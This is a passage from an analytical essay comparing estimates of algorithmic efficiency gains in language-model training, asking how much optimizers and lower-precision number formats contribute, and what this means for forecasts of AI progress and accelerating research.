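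Updated data has since widened the estimate's interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The fit assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a measure of capability. Benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so the team combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale:

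score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. The team then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the training method. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, because models in one family share the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

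e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The LLaMA 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4 times a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and about 20 times. If compute explains less of the improvement, better methods have to explain more. Across the three families, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. Tracking the models with the best methods (the highest b) instead of the highest capability gives 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

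In the Epoch AI article, Anson Ho, who worked on both estimates, gives a personal best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. This includes gains from training after pretraining.

Agreement between estimates can also be misleading, because they may not measure the same trend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three sources that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two concern training, while the third concerns the falling cost of running a model, which the essay attributes mostly to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs.

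### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested where the gains came from by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. At around 10^15 operations, a modern transformer with all the changes they tested was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, the total gain stayed below 100 times, while the 2024 estimate implies 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

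Much of the difference disappears in larger runs, because some changes help more as compute grows. Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. With the irreducible loss subtracted, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The Chinchilla scaling law also helped more in larger runs. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of a larger budget into parameters and less into data, a mistake that did little harm in small runs but more in large ones.

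Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these differences to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the last column gives each one's share of the logarithm of the total:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's scaling advice | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla balance of parameters and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
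| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 times | 100% |

The changes in the first two rows, whose benefit grows with compute, make up 88 percent of the total. The total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate, but over eleven years the gap works out to only about 19 percent a year. Better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could account for that gap.

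The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the result extrapolates over a further factor of 100,000 in compute. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the difference between the scaling exponents by 25 percent, but the exact multiplier is much less certain.

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the older model used as a reference. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts design every year with 4.1 times as much compute, the historical growth rate for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by 63 percent a year, although the developer discovers nothing new:

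| Year | Training compute | Efficiency relative to an LSTM, first year = 1 | Efficiency relative to a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1.63 | 2 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 2.66 | 2 |

Measured against the LSTM, progress is exponential. Measured against the dense transformer, there is a one-time doubling and then no progress.

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han separated the gains differently in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, used up to 10^19 operations per run, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The recipe gain covers all recipe changes from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, including the optimizer, normalization and the learning-rate schedule.

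Changing data and recipe together gave an average gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. That is well below the 44× that multiplying their separate gains would give. Patel and Han warn that small experiments can miss the main benefit of some innovations, which is to make much larger runs possible. Careful data filtering may also matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb mediocre text.

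The ranges for the estimates below are not equivalent, because some are confidence intervals, some are differences between model families, and some are personal judgments.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 estimate, language models to 2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 | 8.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 times | 1–50 | 4.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | 9 times | 3–40 | 3.8 months |
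| Anson Ho's best guess | 10 times | 2–50 | 3.6 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, relative to an LSTM | 2.1 times | – | 11.2 months |
| Patel and Han, small public models | 1.57 times | 1.49–1.65 | 18 months |

### Converting optimizer savings into months

A saving in training compute can be expressed as the time the trend would take to deliver it. If efficiency doubles every T months, a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of s is worth

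T × log2(s)

months of progress. The table gives the result in months for three of the trends above, with the 2024 estimate rounded to 8 months:

| Saving in compute | At 2.1 times a year | At an 8-month doubling | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1.4 times | 5.4 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 2 times | 11.2 | 8.0 | 4.6 |

The faster the trend in algorithmic progress, the fewer months of it a given optimizer gain accounts for. For efficiency to keep doubling every 8 months for five years without other improvements, optimizers would have to cut compute by a factor of about 180. No result for language models comes close. The idealized Gauss-Newton method needed far fewer steps than SOAP, but it isn't an exception because it saved no data at ordinary batch sizes.

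If optimizers stopped improving, the trend in algorithmic progress would barely change. Suppose they had been contributing a 1.4-fold saving every five years, or about 7 percent a year. Without that contribution, an 8-month doubling time would lengthen to about 8.6 months.

An optimizer whose advantage grows with data would contribute more, but still too little to sustain the trend. In the small models that Everett and Qiu trained, ADANA's token saving over AdamW grew by a factor of 1.41 with every tenfold increase in data. If compute budgets grow 4.1 times a year and developers split the growth evenly between parameters and data, data doubles each year. ADANA's advantage would then grow by 11 percent a year, as much as the 8-month trend delivers in 1.2 months. This estimate assumes that a pattern measured by training small models for longer also holds as models grow, which no experiment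 has shown.

### Why lower precision hardly shows up

Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency count operations, and a faster number format leaves that count unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about FlashAttention, a way to compute attention that saves time and energy but not operations.

Switching to 4 bits can even appear to reduce efficiency. In the earlier worked example, a 4-bit run reached the same loss about 5 percent sooner than an 8-bit run but needed 1.22 times as many operations. An estimate based on operations would show an 18 percent fall in efficiency, equal to losing 2.3 months of progress on a trend that doubles efficiency every 8 months.

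The savings from lower precision appear in the cost of computing, which improves more slowly than algorithms do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that hardware delivers about 1.3 times as much performance per dollar each year. At that pace, the speedups from lower precision are worth the following:

| Change in precision | Speedup in training time | Months of hardware progress |
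|---|---|---|
| 16 to 8 bits, NVIDIA's measurement | 1.33 | 13 |
| 8 to 4 bits, NVIDIA's measurement | 1.20 | 8 |
| 8 to 4 bits, after closing the loss gap in the example | 1.05 | 2 |
| 4 to 2 bits, hypothetical chip, ignoring the loss gap | 1.11 | 5 |

The move to 8 bits was worth about a year of hardware progress, and no lower-precision format is likely to match that gain. Some of the 1.3-fold yearly hardware gain may have come from faster low-precision modes. If so, hardware progress would slow once chip makers run out of useful formats. The end of precision gains would therefore make training costs fall more slowly, but it would hardly affect the usual measure of algorithmic efficiency.

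Estimates based on prices are an exception. The same review cites one that measures how fast the price of running open models at a fixed benchmark score has fallen, then divides out hardware improvements. If providers cut prices by serving models in fewer bits, part of that saving could count as algorithmic progress.

### The case for a slowdown

Tim Dettmers, who developed several widely used quantization methods, argued in a December 2025 blog post, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, that this source of progress is nearly exhausted. He wrote that GPU performance per unit of cost peaked around 2018, and that progress since then has come from features that can each be added only once, including 16-bit arithmetic, specialized matrix units, faster memory, 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic. "Now we are at the end," he wrote, because any further change to number formats will trade memory savings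 against speed.

In January 2026, Dettmers added that research on quantization and efficiency was already hitting diminishing returns in 2024, and that this was one reason for leaving the field to work on coding agents. Dettmers knows the subject well and has little obvious interest in declaring it finished. But the formal result behind the claim about number formats concerns running models, not training them.

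Training experiments such as *QuEST*, in which 4 bits gave the best trade-off between precision and model size, support the narrower claim about bits. The broader claim that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully is harder to defend. NVIDIA raised peak 4-bit speed by 50% between the B200 and the B300 without lowering precision, and its next generation is 3.5 times as fast in FP8 as the GB300. But these speeds are per chip, while Dettmers's claim is about performance for the price.

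Optimizers add to the case because most of their gains look like constant factors. Once a developer has switched from AdamW to Muon, it cannot get the same saving again. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent stayed about the same as compute grew.

Dettmers also argues more generally that linear progress requires exponentially growing resources, because related ideas overlap and later ones tend to refine earlier ones. Efficiency has grown exponentially, but so has the research effort behind it. In Tadepalli's calibration, efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year while research staff at leading AI companies grew by a factor of about 2.4. If the same relationship held but staff grew by a factor of only 1.2 a year, efficiency would also grow by a factor of only about 1.2. Companies cannot more than double their research staff every year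 for long, so slower staff growth is a more serious threat to the trend than the end of any one technique, unless AI systems take over much of the research.

Slower growth in compute budgets would also slow measured progress in algorithms if most past gains came from changes that help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that slower compute growth could delay discoveries, because a method that works best in large runs may look useless in small ones.

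### What could replace these gains

The main reply to the exhaustion argument is that the efficiency trend never depended much on optimizers or precision. Optimizers are one of several contributors to the 2.6-fold gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction and to the 3.7-fold gain in Patel and Han's experiment, and precision contributes to neither. Gains from both could end while efficiency kept growing at almost the same rate.

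Other innovations would still have to appear, and data is the most promising source because it has recently contributed so much. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. The two designs are too similar for architecture to explain that, and Ho suspects that better data explains much of it. Distillation and synthetic data can greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. However, that figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, so distillation helps developers catch up more than it helps them train the first model at a new level of performance.

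Better data filtering also has limits, because it uses up a finite stock of text. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are different selections from the same web crawl, and their experiment did not test whether synthetic text can extend that stock.

A new architecture could help more than all the recent optimizers combined, as the transformer did, but such changes are rare. One transition accounted for 72 percent of the reconstructed gain, so the historical average is a poor guide to progress over any particular five years and could be too high or too low.

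Developers can also use existing hardware better. In FirstMark's podcast discussion *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Dan Fu of Together AI replied to Dettmers that current chips still have unused capacity. Training measurements support Fu. DeepSeek-V3 ran at about 19 percent of the H100's peak FP8 speed, so doubling that share would halve the cost of training without any new number format. This gain is also limited, and operation counts don't capture it for the same reason they don't capture the gain from lower precision.

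### Whether AI can speed up the search

AI systems could find improvements faster than people, especially where experiments give quick, clear results. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that much past work on datasets is of this kind, since an automated researcher could train models on different selections of text and keep the best selection. AI agents have already improved optimizer recipes in public contests, mostly by combining known methods.

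Evidence from inside AI companies is hard to use in a forecast. Developers report that AI has sped up their research, but Tadepalli points out that each publishes different statistics and that it is unclear which matter most. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, 2026) sorts Anthropic's model research and development into 378 kinds of task and rates how far AI has automated each, but reports only aggregate shares. Even a complete record of which tasks AI has automated would not show how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving.

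### What forecasts assume

Some forecasts depend more on optimizers and precision than others. Ho and colleagues extrapolate the capability of the best models, which has risen by 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If that trend continues, capability will rise by about 1.65 units by October 2028. On their scale, an optimizer that reduced compute 1.4-fold would add 0.168 × ln(1.4), or about 0.06 units. That is about five weeks of progress, so this forecast changes little whether or not such an optimizer arrives.

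The results on scale pose a greater problem for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, and Epoch AI's *GATE* model. Gundlach and colleagues list both among forecasts that assume smooth exponential gains in training efficiency at any level of compute. This assumption can lead a forecaster to count the same gain twice, because the scaling law of today's transformers already includes the benefit of training them with more compute. A forecast that starts from that law and adds the 63 percent yearly gain measured against an LSTM will overstate effective compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) by a factor of 11.5 after five years. *GATE*'s ceiling and its "fishing out" term do not correct for this double counting.

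Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching a limit. At an 8-month doubling time, that would take almost 27 years. A twofold saving from optimizers would contribute only about 0.3 orders of magnitude. Nearly all of the gain would have to come from elsewhere, so today's optimizer results neither support nor refute the estimate.

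Tadepalli's model is the most sensitive to small changes. It asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of hardware and a fixed number of human researchers. One condition is that each doubling of cumulative research effort must at least double efficiency. The central estimate divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff, both in logarithms:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

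A ratio above 1 meets the condition. If efficiency grew 2.36 times a year instead of 2.51, the ratio would fall to 1, so losing even a modest source of progress could mean the central estimate no longer meets it. Precision may matter more than optimizers here, because the model assumes AI systems that are cheap to run, and using fewer bits makes them cheaper. But the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the uncertainty about the overall rate is far larger than any change these two sources are likely to make. Accelerating progress also requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough, and both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations.

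In Epoch AI's article, Ho argues that earlier models of runaway acceleration contain two errors that push their forecasts in opposite directions. They assume that efficiency grows about threefold a year, which Ho now considers too low. They also attribute all of that growth to research effort, although some of it came from training known designs with more compute. Overall, Ho thinks runaway acceleration is less likely than it once seemed, but still possible.
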